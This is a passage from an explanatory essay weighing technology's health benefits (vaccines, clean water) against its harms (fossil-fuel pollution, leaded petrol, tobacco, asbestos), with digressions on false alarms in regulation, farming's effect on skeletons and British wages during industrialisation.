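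The total is too low in some respects because the counterfactual keeps smallpox eradicated, which leaves out one of vaccination's largest successes, and because vaccines against COVID-19, influenza and the virus that causes cervical cancer are missing. Other choices may make it too high, since without a measles vaccine, frightened parents might have kept their children away from crowds. Shattock and colleagues could not carry the uncertainty through every stage of the modelling, and they warn against reading their intervals as bounds on the total. WHO paid for the study and employs several of its authors.

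Two narrower studies reached different totals partly because they counted averted deaths differently. *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* found that vaccination averted 37 million deaths in 98 poorer countries between 2000 and 2019 (interval 30 to 48 million). Toor, Echeverria-Londono and colleagues (2021), in *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries*, estimated 50 million for vaccinations given in the same years (interval 41 to 62 million). The second study covers more countries, but it also includes deaths that those vaccinations will prevent later. For example, if a girl's hepatitis B vaccination in 2015 prevents her from dying of liver disease in 2060, only the second study counts that averted death.

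Economists have also used the value of a statistical life to estimate what longer life is worth in dollars. Jones and Summers report that Nordhaus, in separate work, set this value at $3 million (in 1990 dollars) and found that the yearly gains from rising life expectancy exceeded the measured growth in Americans' consumption of goods and services. They also report that Murphy and Topel, who valued better health as well as longer life, found benefits several times as large as the increase in health spending.

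The counterfactual in these valuations is a population that still faces an earlier year's death rates. It is much cruder than the one for vaccines because it removes every cause of the improvement at once. The results measure the value of living longer, whether it comes from antibiotics, better food or giving up cigarettes. They also apply a price derived from small risks to a very large change, so they are at best a rough guide to scale.

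### Technology, income or government?

Infant mortality would have fallen a long way since 1974 even without vaccines. Shattock and colleagues attribute 40 per cent of the worldwide decline to vaccination. The share ranges from 21 per cent in WHO's Western Pacific region to 52 per cent in Africa. Even this share depended on delivery as well as invention. The vaccines against measles, polio, tetanus and whooping cough all existed in 1974, but fewer than 5 per cent of the world's children were getting the full course against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By 2019 the figure was 86 per cent, because governments and charities had paid for the doses and organised clinics to give them.

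Historians and economists have argued for decades about what caused the earlier and larger fall in death rates in Europe and North America. The physician Thomas McKeown and the economic historian Robert Fogel credited rising incomes and better nutrition. If they were right, technology deserves some credit for making people richer, but medicine and engineering deserve much less. More recent reviews emphasise public health, especially clean water. In one of them, Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney conclude that "knowledge, science and technology are the keys to any coherent explanation."

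These explanations overlap, so their shares need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a water filter saves 100 lives a year in a city that needed both the invention and the power to raise taxes to build it. If either had been missing, all 100 people would have died, so each is responsible for 100 lives even though the filter saved only 100 in total. We therefore can't use an estimate of the filter's effect to decide how much credit engineers deserve relative to city governments.

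### The case of clean water

Even the effect of the filters alone has proved hard to measure. The most influential estimate comes from Cutler and Miller's 2005 paper, *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*. American cities began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years, so Cutler and Miller could compare cities that had started with cities that had not. They used data from 13 cities between 1900 and 1936, and adjusted for each city's trend and population make-up. They concluded that clean water explained 43 per cent of the fall in total mortality and 74 per cent of the fall in infant mortality, and returned more than $23 for each dollar spent.

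The first correction was to the arithmetic. Cutler and Miller's model estimated changes in the logarithm of mortality, which they had read as percentage changes. Clean water's estimated effect on infant mortality was a fall of 0.46 in the logarithm, which is a fall of 37 per cent. Infant mortality had fallen by 62 per cent overall, so clean water's share was 37/62, or about 59 per cent. Their *Erratum* lowers clean water's share of the decline in total mortality only from 43 to 41 per cent, because log changes are close to percentage changes when both are small.

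The second correction, to the data, weakened the finding more than the first. Anderson, Charles and Rees report in a research brief for the Cato Institute that 79 of the 410 infant death counts had been copied incorrectly. Correcting them cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality by about two-thirds.

The same three economists also collected their own data on 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. In *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2019), they found that water filtration sharply reduced typhoid deaths and lowered infant mortality by 11 to 12 per cent. If infant mortality fell about as much in their cities as in Cutler and Miller's, filtration explains less than a fifth of that decline. Its estimated effect on total mortality was 1 to 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. They found little evidence that chlorination,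 sewage treatment or bacterial standards for milk helped.

Cutler and Miller (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline*, accept that the data contained mistakes and that the effect on infants is smaller than they first thought. But they still attribute 38 per cent of the fall in total mortality to filtration. Part of the remaining disagreement is about each city's population between censuses, which affects every death rate.

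The causes of death give some reason to doubt the larger figure. Typhoid caused only about 2.4 per cent of deaths in Cutler and Miller's cities in 1900. In their corrected results, water-borne diseases account for about 5 of the 41 percentage points credited to clean water, while pneumonia, tuberculosis, meningitis and diphtheria account for 20. Perhaps dirty water left people too weak to survive other infections. Ferrie and Troesken found that deaths from pneumonia and tuberculosis in Chicago also fell after the city began drawing water from further out in Lake Michigan. But cities that built filters may have been improving in other ways at the same time, and the filters would then get credit for those improvements too.

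The smaller estimate is for large American cities, and clean water may have done more elsewhere. Every major American city had sewers by the early 1900s, so Anderson and colleagues could not test the effect of introducing them. Alsan and Goldin studied 60 Massachusetts municipalities from 1880 to 1920 and found that clean water and sewers together explained about a third of the fall in child mortality and nearly half of the fall in infant mortality. Anderson and colleagues suggest that better living conditions and nutrition also lowered deaths in the large cities after 1900, but they call this "an educated guess."

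### From the average to one invention

Jones and Summers's ratio of 13.3 is an average, so it would be the same whether every project returned $13.30 per dollar or one in a hundred returned $1,330 and the rest returned nothing. A harmful product can also raise the ratio, because sales of leaded petrol added to GDP and the poisoning mostly did not reduce GDP.

Studies of single inventions are more specific, but economists rarely study failures, so the results describe inventions that already seemed worth studying. The best-known study, Zvi Griliches's 1958 paper on hybrid corn, found $7 of benefits for each dollar of research. Across 37 industrial innovations in two later studies, the median return to society was 71 per cent a year.

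The return on a government's next dollar of research may differ from the average, because extra spending yields less if researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work. Jones and Summers calculate that an extra dollar returns $3.70 in their most pessimistic case, where doubling research effort raises its output by only 17 per cent, and $11.40 in their most optimistic case. Choosing among projects is harder still. They cite a study of a prominent venture capital firm in which partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted how the investments turned out, even though the partners were trying to predict only profit.

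The effects of water filters are easier to isolate than those of most technologies because cities adopted them in different years, they had a narrow purpose, and officials recorded deaths by cause. Even so, the two teams' estimates of the effect on total mortality differ by a factor of five or more. The car's effects are much harder to isolate because it spread alongside new roads, suburbs and rising incomes, and no comparable country went without it.

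## How large have the harms been, and were they foreseen?

Jones and Summers calculated a return of about $13 for each dollar of research, but that figure leaves out most of the damage that technology does to health. A few technologies have each killed hundreds of thousands or millions of people a year. In several cases, someone gave a credible warning decades before governments acted.

### Five large harms

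| Technology | Deaths a year | Method and uncertainty | What it bought | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels (outdoor air pollution only) | 1 to 5 million | Models of exposure and risk; very uncertain | Most of the world's energy | Smoke controls and gas for decades; now often solar, wind or nuclear power |
| Leaded petrol | Perhaps 1.2 million before the phase-out | Rough global extrapolation; very uncertain | Engines that ran without knocking | Alcohol blends in the 1920s; better refining later |
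| Road vehicles (crashes only) | 1.2 million | Official counts, corrected for missing reports; fairly firm | Fast travel and freight from door to door | In part: trams, trains, safer cars and roads |
| Cigarettes | Over 7 million, including other tobacco | Long-term comparisons of smokers and non-smokers; fairly firm | Pleasure, and relief from craving | Nicotine gum and patches, from about 1980 |
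| Asbestos | Over 200,000 | Estimates of exposure at work; probably too low | Cheap fireproofing and insulation | Glass and mineral fibres, for most uses |

The figures for crashes, tobacco and asbestos come from WHO. More than half of the people who die in crashes are pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. The tobacco figure includes about 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke. The asbestos figure excludes people exposed outside work, for example by washing a husband's overalls.

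Doctors almost never record air pollution as a cause of death, so researchers have to estimate its toll. They work out how much people in each place breathe in of fine particulate matter, which consists of particles less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre wide that lodge deep in the lungs. They then apply the extra risk of death found in long-term studies comparing cleaner and dirtier places, and use atmospheric models to trace the pollution to its sources.

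Estimates of deaths from fossil fuel air pollution vary a great deal. Lelieveld, Haines, Burnett and colleagues (2023), in *Air pollution deaths attributable to fossil fuels*, estimate 5.1 million in 2019 (interval 3.6 to 6.3 million). According to Scimex's press summary, *Fossil fuels account for 5 million extra air pollution deaths per year*, this is higher than most earlier estimates. *Source sector and fuel contributions to ambient PM2.5 and attributable mortality* gives one of the lowest, 1.05 million in 2017 (interval 0.74 to 1.36 million). The intervals don't come close to overlapping, so they can't include all the uncertainty about method.

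The estimates differ for two reasons, each of which accounts for a factor of about 2.2. The higher estimate has 8.3 million deaths from all outdoor air pollution, compared with about 3.8 million in the lower one. It also attributes 61 per cent of them to fossil fuels, compared with 27 per cent. A change of method can raise an estimate by more than years of cleaner air reduce it. *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* gave 1.2 million deaths from fossil-fuel particles in 2020. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* gave 2.09 million for 2021. It found that the toll had been falling, but its figure was higher because it used newer estimates of how dangerous the particles are.

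People foresaw some of these harms much better than others. Anyone could see that cars could hit people. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer by 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, by 1960, yet world production kept growing until the late 1970s. Strong evidence against cigarettes came late. Factories began rolling them by machine in the 1880s, but the studies that persuaded most doctors of the link with lung cancer appeared only in 1950, when smoking was already common in rich countries.

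### Pollution in the national accounts

Judging whether an activity was worthwhile requires weighing its benefits as well as its death toll. *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) compared the damage from each American industry's air pollution with what the industry added to the economy.

The researchers defined an industry's gross external damage as its emissions multiplied by their marginal damage, which is the harm done by one more ton. Marginal damage depends on place, because a ton of soot released upwind of a city reaches more people than a ton released in a desert. The researchers first modeled the total damage from all American emissions in 2002. They then added one ton of one pollutant at one source, ran the model again and took the difference. Repeating this for six pollutants at 10,000 sources gave them 60,000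 estimates of marginal damage. They multiplied each estimate by the tons emitted and added up the results for each industry.

The damage is compared with the industry's value added, which is the value of what it sells minus what it buys from other firms. Value added pays for wages, rent and profits. Coal-fired power stations did $53.4 billion of damage in 2002, which was 2.2 times their value added. Early deaths made up 94 per cent of that damage, so the ratio depends heavily on how many deaths the pollution causes and the dollar value assigned to each.

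| Assumption | Coal's damage ÷ value added |
|---|---|
| VSL of $6 million, converted into years of life | 2.20 |
| VSL of $2 million instead | 0.78 |
| VSL of $10 million instead | 3.63 |
| Deadlier particles, as a second health study found | 4.83 |
| VSL of $6 million for every death, whatever the victim's age | 5.63 |

This is the source of the often-quoted range of 0.8 to 5.6. Age has the largest effect because air pollution kills mostly old people. In the main estimate, six other industries also did damage worth more than the value they added: waste incineration (6.7 times its value added), oil-fired power (5.1), sewage treatment (4.7), stone quarrying (1.9), marinas (1.5) and manufacturing of some petroleum and coal products (1.4). Changing the assumptions raises or lowers all the ratios together but barely changes their order.

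The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the paper rejects the conclusion that Americans would have been better off without coal power. Value added, like GDP, leaves out consumer surplus, which is very large for electricity. Similarly, the accounts value a sewage works by the fees it charges, although a town without one would lose much more than the fees.

The ratio also describes the industry at its existing level of pollution, which can change. Suppose a power station has a value added of $100 million a year and does $220 million of damage, and that equipment costing $30 million a year would remove four-fifths of the damage. With the equipment, the station's value added would be $70 million and its damage $44 million, so it would be worth having even without counting consumer surplus. But if its owners don't have to pay for the damage, they have no financial reason to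 buy the equipment.

Muller and colleagues had direct evidence that most coal stations could have removed one more ton of sulphur dioxide for less than the cost of the harm it did. Stations needed a permit for every ton they released and could trade permits, so the permit price shows roughly what removing one more ton would have cost. The researchers calculated that an efficient limit would have cut the damage by about $30 billion a year while raising the cost of controls slightly. Electricity would have become more expensive, and people would have used somewhat less of it.

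With carbon dioxide included, the accounts put the damage from coal at about 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour and from natural gas at about 0.6 cents. Replacing coal with gas would therefore have been worthwhile wherever gas-fired electricity cost less than 3 cents more per kilowatt-hour. Households paid an average of 8.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity at the time.

These figures have two weaknesses, one that may overstate the damage and one that understates it. Muller and colleagues valued every ton of emissions at the damage done by the last ton, much as national accountants value every unit of a good at its market price. This overstates the total if the earlier tons did less harm. But they valued carbon dioxide at only about $7 a ton. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a figure of about $190. Even after adjusting for inflation, that value would make coal's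 climate damage several times its damage to health.

American air has become much cleaner since 2002. Muller (2014), in *Toward the Measurement of Net Economic Welfare*, estimated that air pollution damage fell from 5.4 per cent of the economy's value added in 2002 to 3.0 per cent in 2008. For utilities, it fell from 96 per cent of their own value added to under 50 per cent. The 2011 paper's estimate for utilities in 2002 was only 34 per cent. Giving deaths at every age the same value would account for most of this difference, so the trend within each study is more informative than a comparison between the two. The slowing economy had reduced emissions by 2008, but new rules had also made coal power stations cut their sulphur and nitrogen oxides sharply. Subtracting the damage lowers the level of output but raises its growth between 2002 and 2005 from 2.76 to 3.07 per cent a year, because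 the damage was shrinking.

*Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman et al., 2023) linked particles from coal power stations to an average of about 43,000 deaths a year among Americans aged 65 and over between 1999 and 2007, but only about 1,600 in 2020. By then, some stations had closed and others had fitted scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. Americans avoided most of these deaths without giving up electricity, which is strong evidence that the earlier level of pollution was a failure of regulation.

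### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engine knock, in which part of the fuel explodes too early. Knock damages engines and limits how far they can compress their fuel, so preventing it allowed car makers to build more powerful and efficient engines. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

Lead was already a notorious poison. "Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'", Herbert Needleman and David Gee's chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, takes its title from an ancient Greek description of lead poisoning. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned that lead dust would collect along busy streets. Two years later five men making tetraethyl lead, the petrol additive, at a Standard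 Oil refinery in New Jersey died, some after hallucinations and violent fits, and dozens of their colleagues fell ill. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol for a time.

The Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, held a conference on the question in May 1925. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, opposed the fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. The manufacturers replied that the men had died from handling the concentrated liquid, that drivers would be exposed to only traces of lead, and that the country needed the fuel.

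The manufacturers suspended sales while a committee investigated. Its researchers examined 252 drivers and garage workers over about seven months. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban as long as the industry handled the fuel properly. It added that longer exposure might give a different result, and asked the government to continue the research. The government did not, and for the next four decades most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the lead and car industries. Kehoe argued that everyone naturally has some lead in their body and that it does no harm below a certain level.

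Alternatives to leaded petrol existed from the start. Midgley himself had shown that blending alcohol with petrol prevented knock. But alcohol was more expensive, because it had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel, while a gallon needed only a few grams of lead. General Motors could also patent the use of tetraethyl lead but not the use of alcohol. Over the following decades, refiners also learned to make petrol that resisted knock with little or no additive.

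The evidence that Clark and Henderson lacked took forty years to appear. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors. If he was right, Kehoe's "natural" level was a result of pollution. In 1979 Needleman and his colleagues measured the lead in children's milk teeth and found that the children with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, after adjusting for their parents' education and other differences.

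Lead began to be removed from petrol partly because it ruins catalytic converters, which American car makers started to fit in 1975 to meet limits on other exhaust gases. New cars therefore needed unleaded petrol. The average American's blood lead then fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, and in the early years it closely followed sales of leaded petrol. This persuaded many doubters that petrol had been a main source. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, a century after Midgley's discovery.

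McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, used blood surveys and records of petrol use to estimate that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. That is an average of 2.6 points each, and about 6 for people born in the late 1960s. The estimate applies a relationship found in studies of children to a whole population, so the total is probably not accurate to three digits.

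Heart disease probably accounts for most of lead's deaths, because lead raises blood pressure and damages arteries. *Low-level lead exposure and mortality in US adults* (Lanphear and colleagues, 2018) followed about 14,000 adults for up to two decades and attributed 256,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease in the United States to lead. Worldwide, WHO attributes about 1.5 million deaths in 2021 to lead. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) estimated 5.5 million deaths in 2019 from heart disease alone. All three figures include lead from paint, batteries, pipes and cookware, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many of today's deaths were caused by leaded petrol. People with more lead in their blood are also more likely to smoke and to be poor, which researchers can adjust for only imperfectly. The figure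 of 1.2 million deaths a year in the first table, which the United Nations Environment Programme used when it announced the end of leaded petrol, is extrapolated from a 2011 study and is no more reliable than these.

### Why the count came so late

Lead killed the refinery workers within days, in one building, with symptoms that any doctor would notice. Its effect on everyone else was harder to see. Nobody can tell that, without lead exposure, a particular child would have scored three points higher, or a man who had a heart attack at 70 would have had it at 74. Researchers can detect the harm only by comparing large groups, and by the 1950s there was no group of city dwellers without lead in their blood.

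A small average loss in IQ can do serious damage. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of people score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability. If everyone lost 2.6 points, that share would rise to about 3.4 per cent, an increase of about half, though no parent or teacher would notice the change in a typical child.

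The 1925 committee made the easily repeated mistake of looking for cases of poisoning among a few hundred adults over some months, when the damage was slightly worse health in millions of people over decades. A study of that size could have detected a fuel that killed drivers quickly, but not finding such rapid harm was weak evidence that the fuel was safe. Drivers noticed a smoother engine on the first day, while the harm built up slowly, so any early assessment was likely to be too favourable.

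It also mattered that firms profiting from lead funded most of the research, because they had no reason to look for subtle effects. The people losing a few IQ points each did not know they had anything to investigate.

### Are warnings usually false alarms?

Henderson's prediction is famous because it came true. To judge how much weight to give the next warning, we also need to know about the warnings that were wrong. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched for cases in which regulators had acted on a danger that turned out not to exist. They were testing a common objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious suspected harm before the science is certain.

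They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms or overreactions. They accepted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence" (a likelihood of at least 67 per cent) that the suspected danger was absent. The 88 cases divide as follows.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
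| The science was still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have created another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The 28 real risks include acid rain, the loss of the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. The four false alarms were the cancer warning that the United States required on saccharin from 1977, the long reluctance to approve food irradiation, the planting of extra maize in 1971 against a blight that did little damage that year, and the 1976 swine flu vaccinations.

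The flu case shows that a sensible decision can lead to a false alarm. A new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the 1918 virus, and every new strain scientists had observed until then had caused a major epidemic. President Ford asked for enough vaccine for the whole population, and about 40 million people received it before officials stopped the programme. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in about one recipient in 100,000 to 200,000.

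The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost about $225 million. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed some 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all of that loss, a 6 per cent chance of a repeat would have justified the spending, and the experts thought the chance was much higher. However, one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. The advisory committee never seriously discussed this, although it might have avoided most of the injuries. (Officials feared that they could not distribute the doses in time.)

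Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. But their review covers only accusations of overreaction, many of them from a handful of books by critics of regulation, so it can't show how common false alarms are among warnings in general. By a strict standard, four of the 88 accusations were right. This is good evidence that the critics exaggerated, since they would presumably have chosen their best examples.

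Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier version of the review labelled uncertain risks as "real", for instance by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Some of the verdicts do look doubtful. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe. The totals also depend heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. If regulators had acted in all of them and every one proved harmless, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. If half proved harmless, there would be 20 and 44. The evidence on one unsettled case, mobile phones, has since become more reassuring, as a 2024 review commissioned by WHO found no link with brain cancer.

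Some harmful scares fall outside the definition because no regulator acted. The maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, withdrew it from sale in 1983 after many lawsuits claimed that it caused birth defects. Large studies found no such effect, and the same combination of ingredients returned to American pharmacies in 2013. Women went without an effective treatment for thirty years, yet Hansen and Tickner list the case as an "unregulated alarm". They put the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism in the same category. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but many British parents refused it.

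A fairer estimate of how often warnings are right needs a list that was not compiled to prove a point. The sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had collected in the 1970s, and judged them using evidence that had built up over another generation. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Valid warnings more often began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than with government officials or campaigners. The amount of press coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was valid.

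The sample is small and includes only warnings that became news. But a rate of 58 per cent is a reasonable starting point, and it is high enough that the failure of other warnings doesn't justify dismissing one from qualified scientists. It is also low enough that acting on every warning would do real harm, including deaths when people reject a useful technology. Hansen and Tickner think that regulators discover false alarms quickly and that these alarms hurt few people. The irradiation case suggests otherwise, because it lasted for decades, and people who caught an infection from food had no way of knowing that irradiation would have made the food safe.

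### Which of them did more harm than good?

Leaded petrol is the clearest case of net harm. Its benefit was modest: it avoided the extra cost of preventing engine knock in some other way. In 1985, the EPA estimated that a deep cut in the lead content of petrol would bring about $10 of benefits for each dollar of extra refining cost, when the effect on adults' blood pressure was included. The case against lead was weaker in 1925, when refining was cruder and alcohol, another way to prevent knock, was expensive, but lead was already harming children.

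Cigarettes almost certainly belong in the same group. People smoke more than five trillion a year, and roughly one death results for every million smoked. If each death takes ten years of life, valued at $250,000 a year, a cigarette does $2.50 of harm. Because the deaths come late, discounting at 3 per cent over 30 years reduces this to about $1, or $20 for a packet of 20. In a country with a tenth of the income, the harm would be $2 a packet. For smoking to be worthwhile, a packet would have to be worth at least that much more to the typical smoker than its price. It may be to some, but most smokers began as teenagers, and about two-thirds of American smokers say in surveys that they want to stop, so their purchases are poor evidence of what smoking is worth to them.

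Whether asbestos did more good than harm depends on when it was used. Early in the twentieth century there were few alternatives for insulating ships' boilers or fireproofing theatres, and asbestos must have saved some people from burning. But most of the world's asbestos was mined later, when builders could have used other materials and doctors knew that it caused cancer. That later use probably did more harm than good, by enough to make asbestos a net loss overall.

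Road vehicles probably did more good than harm, at least in rich countries. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and the country has about 285 million vehicles. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the deaths amount to about $1,400 per vehicle each year, and many owners would pay more than that to keep their car. But the calculation leaves out exhaust and noise, and it compares having a car with having no car, rather than with having a good tram network.

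Fossil fuels are the hardest to judge because they did so much good and so much harm. Without coal, and later oil, people probably could not have made steel, fertiliser and electricity on anything like the same scale before the late twentieth century, and much of the gain in income and life expectancy depended on these. The benefits so far very probably exceed the harms. But a large share of the harm was avoidable, and future generations will bear most of the climate damage. Continuing to burn coal where a cleaner source costs about the same is much harder to defend.

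### Harms inside the baseline

Estimates of the deaths now caused by fossil-fuel pollution, crashes, tobacco and asbestos add up to between 9 and 14 million a year, or about 16 to 23 per cent of the 60 million deaths worldwide. This total counts some deaths twice, because a smoker in a polluted city who dies of a heart attack may appear in two of the estimates. But it leaves out deaths from lead, alcohol, weapons and a warmer climate. Asbestos accounts for about 0.3 per cent of deaths worldwide and cigarettes for about 12 per cent, so the claim that technology's harms are small beside existing death and disease is true of asbestos but not of cigarettes.

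A deeper problem with the comparison is that the baseline already includes these deaths. Someone who argues that a new technology's risks are small beside 60 million deaths a year is counting the victims of earlier technologies as a reason to accept the new one. By this reasoning, each harmful product makes the next one easier to excuse. If the invention of cigarettes raises a society's yearly deaths from 53 million to 60 million, one million deaths from the next product will be a smaller share of the total.

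This isn't a reason to subtract all such deaths. A person dying of lung cancer would benefit from a cure whatever caused the disease, and new inventions sometimes reduce the harm done by old ones, as solar panels do when they replace coal. But many of these deaths, like many child deaths, could be prevented without new inventions, because governments already know how to tax cigarettes, fit scrubbers and lower speed limits.

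Heart disease and cancer cause half of all deaths partly because vaccines, clean water and better food let most people live long enough to develop them. The modern pattern of disease is therefore not entirely a harm of technology. Someone who would have died of measles at 3 and instead dies of a stroke at 80 has gained 77 years, even if technology caused the stroke.

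## Did the people who lived through the largest transitions gain?

Totals taken over a century can hide the losses of a generation. Some pessimists about technology think the largest transitions usually left one or more generations worse off. They accept that farming and industry eventually brought enormous gains, but they argue that farming at first harmed most of the people it affected, for about ten thousand years, and that industry did the same for about a century. On this view, early farmers ate worse and caught more diseases than foragers had, while their rulers grew rich and fought larger wars. Factory workers breathed smoke and lost fingers in machines long before their descendants got clean water and higher wages.

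The argument works only if these people were worse off than they would have been without the new technology. Showing that they led hard lives isn't enough, because foragers and eighteenth-century farm labourers led hard lives too.

### What farming did to bones

Nobody recorded how the first farmers fared, so archaeologists study their skeletons. Children who go hungry or often fall ill grow less, which makes adult height a rough measure of childhood health. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found falling height in 14 analyses, covering Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. The fall was unusually large in South Asia, about 9 centimetres for men, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*. Hunger or illness in childhood also leaves permanent defects in tooth enamel, and *The Elevated Susceptibility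 to Diabetes in India* describes such defects from the period when farming emerged in South Asia.

The likely causes are a poorer diet and more disease. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* explains that early farmers faced a greater risk of famine, their crops gave them a narrower range of nutrients, and they ate less animal protein than hunters did. They also lived in permanent settlements, where infections spread more easily. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth after farming arrived, followed by gradual improvement over 6,000 years.

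Some of the fall in height may be due to ancestry rather than health. Using ancient DNA, *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European hunter-gatherers carried more of the gene variants that make people tall, and that the height predicted from people's DNA dropped sharply when farming arrived. Farmers who moved into Europe from the Middle East would have been shorter than the people they replaced even on the same diet. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of skeletons with the heights predicted from their DNA. Early farmers were still about 4 centimetres shorter than expected, relative to earlier foragers, so ancestry probably explains only part of the fall.

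A harder objection is that a cemetery contains only people who died, so archaeologists can't see how many others survived. Suppose 100 children fall seriously ill in each of two communities. Among the foragers, 70 die within days, too soon for the illness to mark their bones, and 30 grow up short with damaged teeth. Among the farmers, 40 die and 60 grow up with the same signs of illness. An archaeologist would find twice as many damaged adults among the farmers, though fewer of their children had died. Archaeologists call this the osteological paradox. It could explain the evidence only if sick children survived more often in farming villages, which is hard to believe if those villages had worse food and more infections. Still, the number of damaged skeletons is not a reliable measure of how many people were sick.

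Estimates of how long people lived are weaker still. In a growing population, recent births outnumber earlier ones, so children make up a larger share of burials even if each person's chances of survival stay the same. Suppose 40 per cent of children die soon after birth and everyone else dies at 50. Children account for 40 per cent of burials if the number of births is constant, but 52 per cent if it grows by 1 per cent a year. Farming populations did grow, though rarely that fast for long, so an archaeologist who took the average age at death as life expectancy would wrongly conclude that life expectancy had fallen.

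### Why farmers stayed poor

The first people to take up farming may have gained from it, which could explain why so many did so if farming made people less healthy. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* notes that in some places people became slightly taller at first, and that the long decline in height came later. In other regions, including some that took up wet rice, height hardly changed or even rose.

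Population growth can explain a gain followed by a loss. Until about 1800, extra food mostly ended up supporting more people rather than better-fed ones. The economic historian Gregory Clark calls this the "iron link between population and living standards" (*A Farewell to Alms*, 2007, quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, 2023). Under these conditions, a population grows until hunger and disease raise deaths to the level of births. Foragers had to space their children widely because, as Yglesias points out, an adult on the move can carry only one baby. Settled mothers could have children closer together. With more births at any given level of food, the population grew until people were hungrier than before, and by then there were too many of them to go back to foraging.

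It is hard to say whom farming harmed, because foraging supports far fewer people on the same land, and most later farmers would never have existed without farming. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, farming can hardly have harmed them. On an impersonal view, which also counts possible people, their lives may be a benefit, even if they were shorter and sicker than foragers' lives. The clearest victims are the foragers whom farmers killed or drove off good land.

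Violence could change the comparison in either direction. Yglesias thinks mobile groups often fought one another, in which case settling down may have saved lives. But much of the evidence for violent foragers comes from groups that anthropologists observed in recent centuries, after farmers and states had taken the best land. Those groups may have fought more than foragers did when land was plentiful.

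The skeletons are good evidence that many early farmers had worse health in childhood than the foragers before them. Health recovered at different speeds in different places, so the skeletons don't support ten thousand years of unbroken harm. They also can't show that farmers' lives were worse overall.

### British wages from 1780 to 1870

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, used British wage books, price lists and censuses to compare the growth of output per worker with the growth of real wages, which are wages adjusted for the cost of living. Friedrich Engels had complained in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on their workers' misery. Allen found that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. The table gives his yearly growth rates and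 the total growth over each period.

| Period | Output per worker, % a year | Real wage, % a year | Output per worker, total | Real wage, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 | +11% | +17% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 | +21% | 0% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 | +40% | +29% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 | +51% | +89% |

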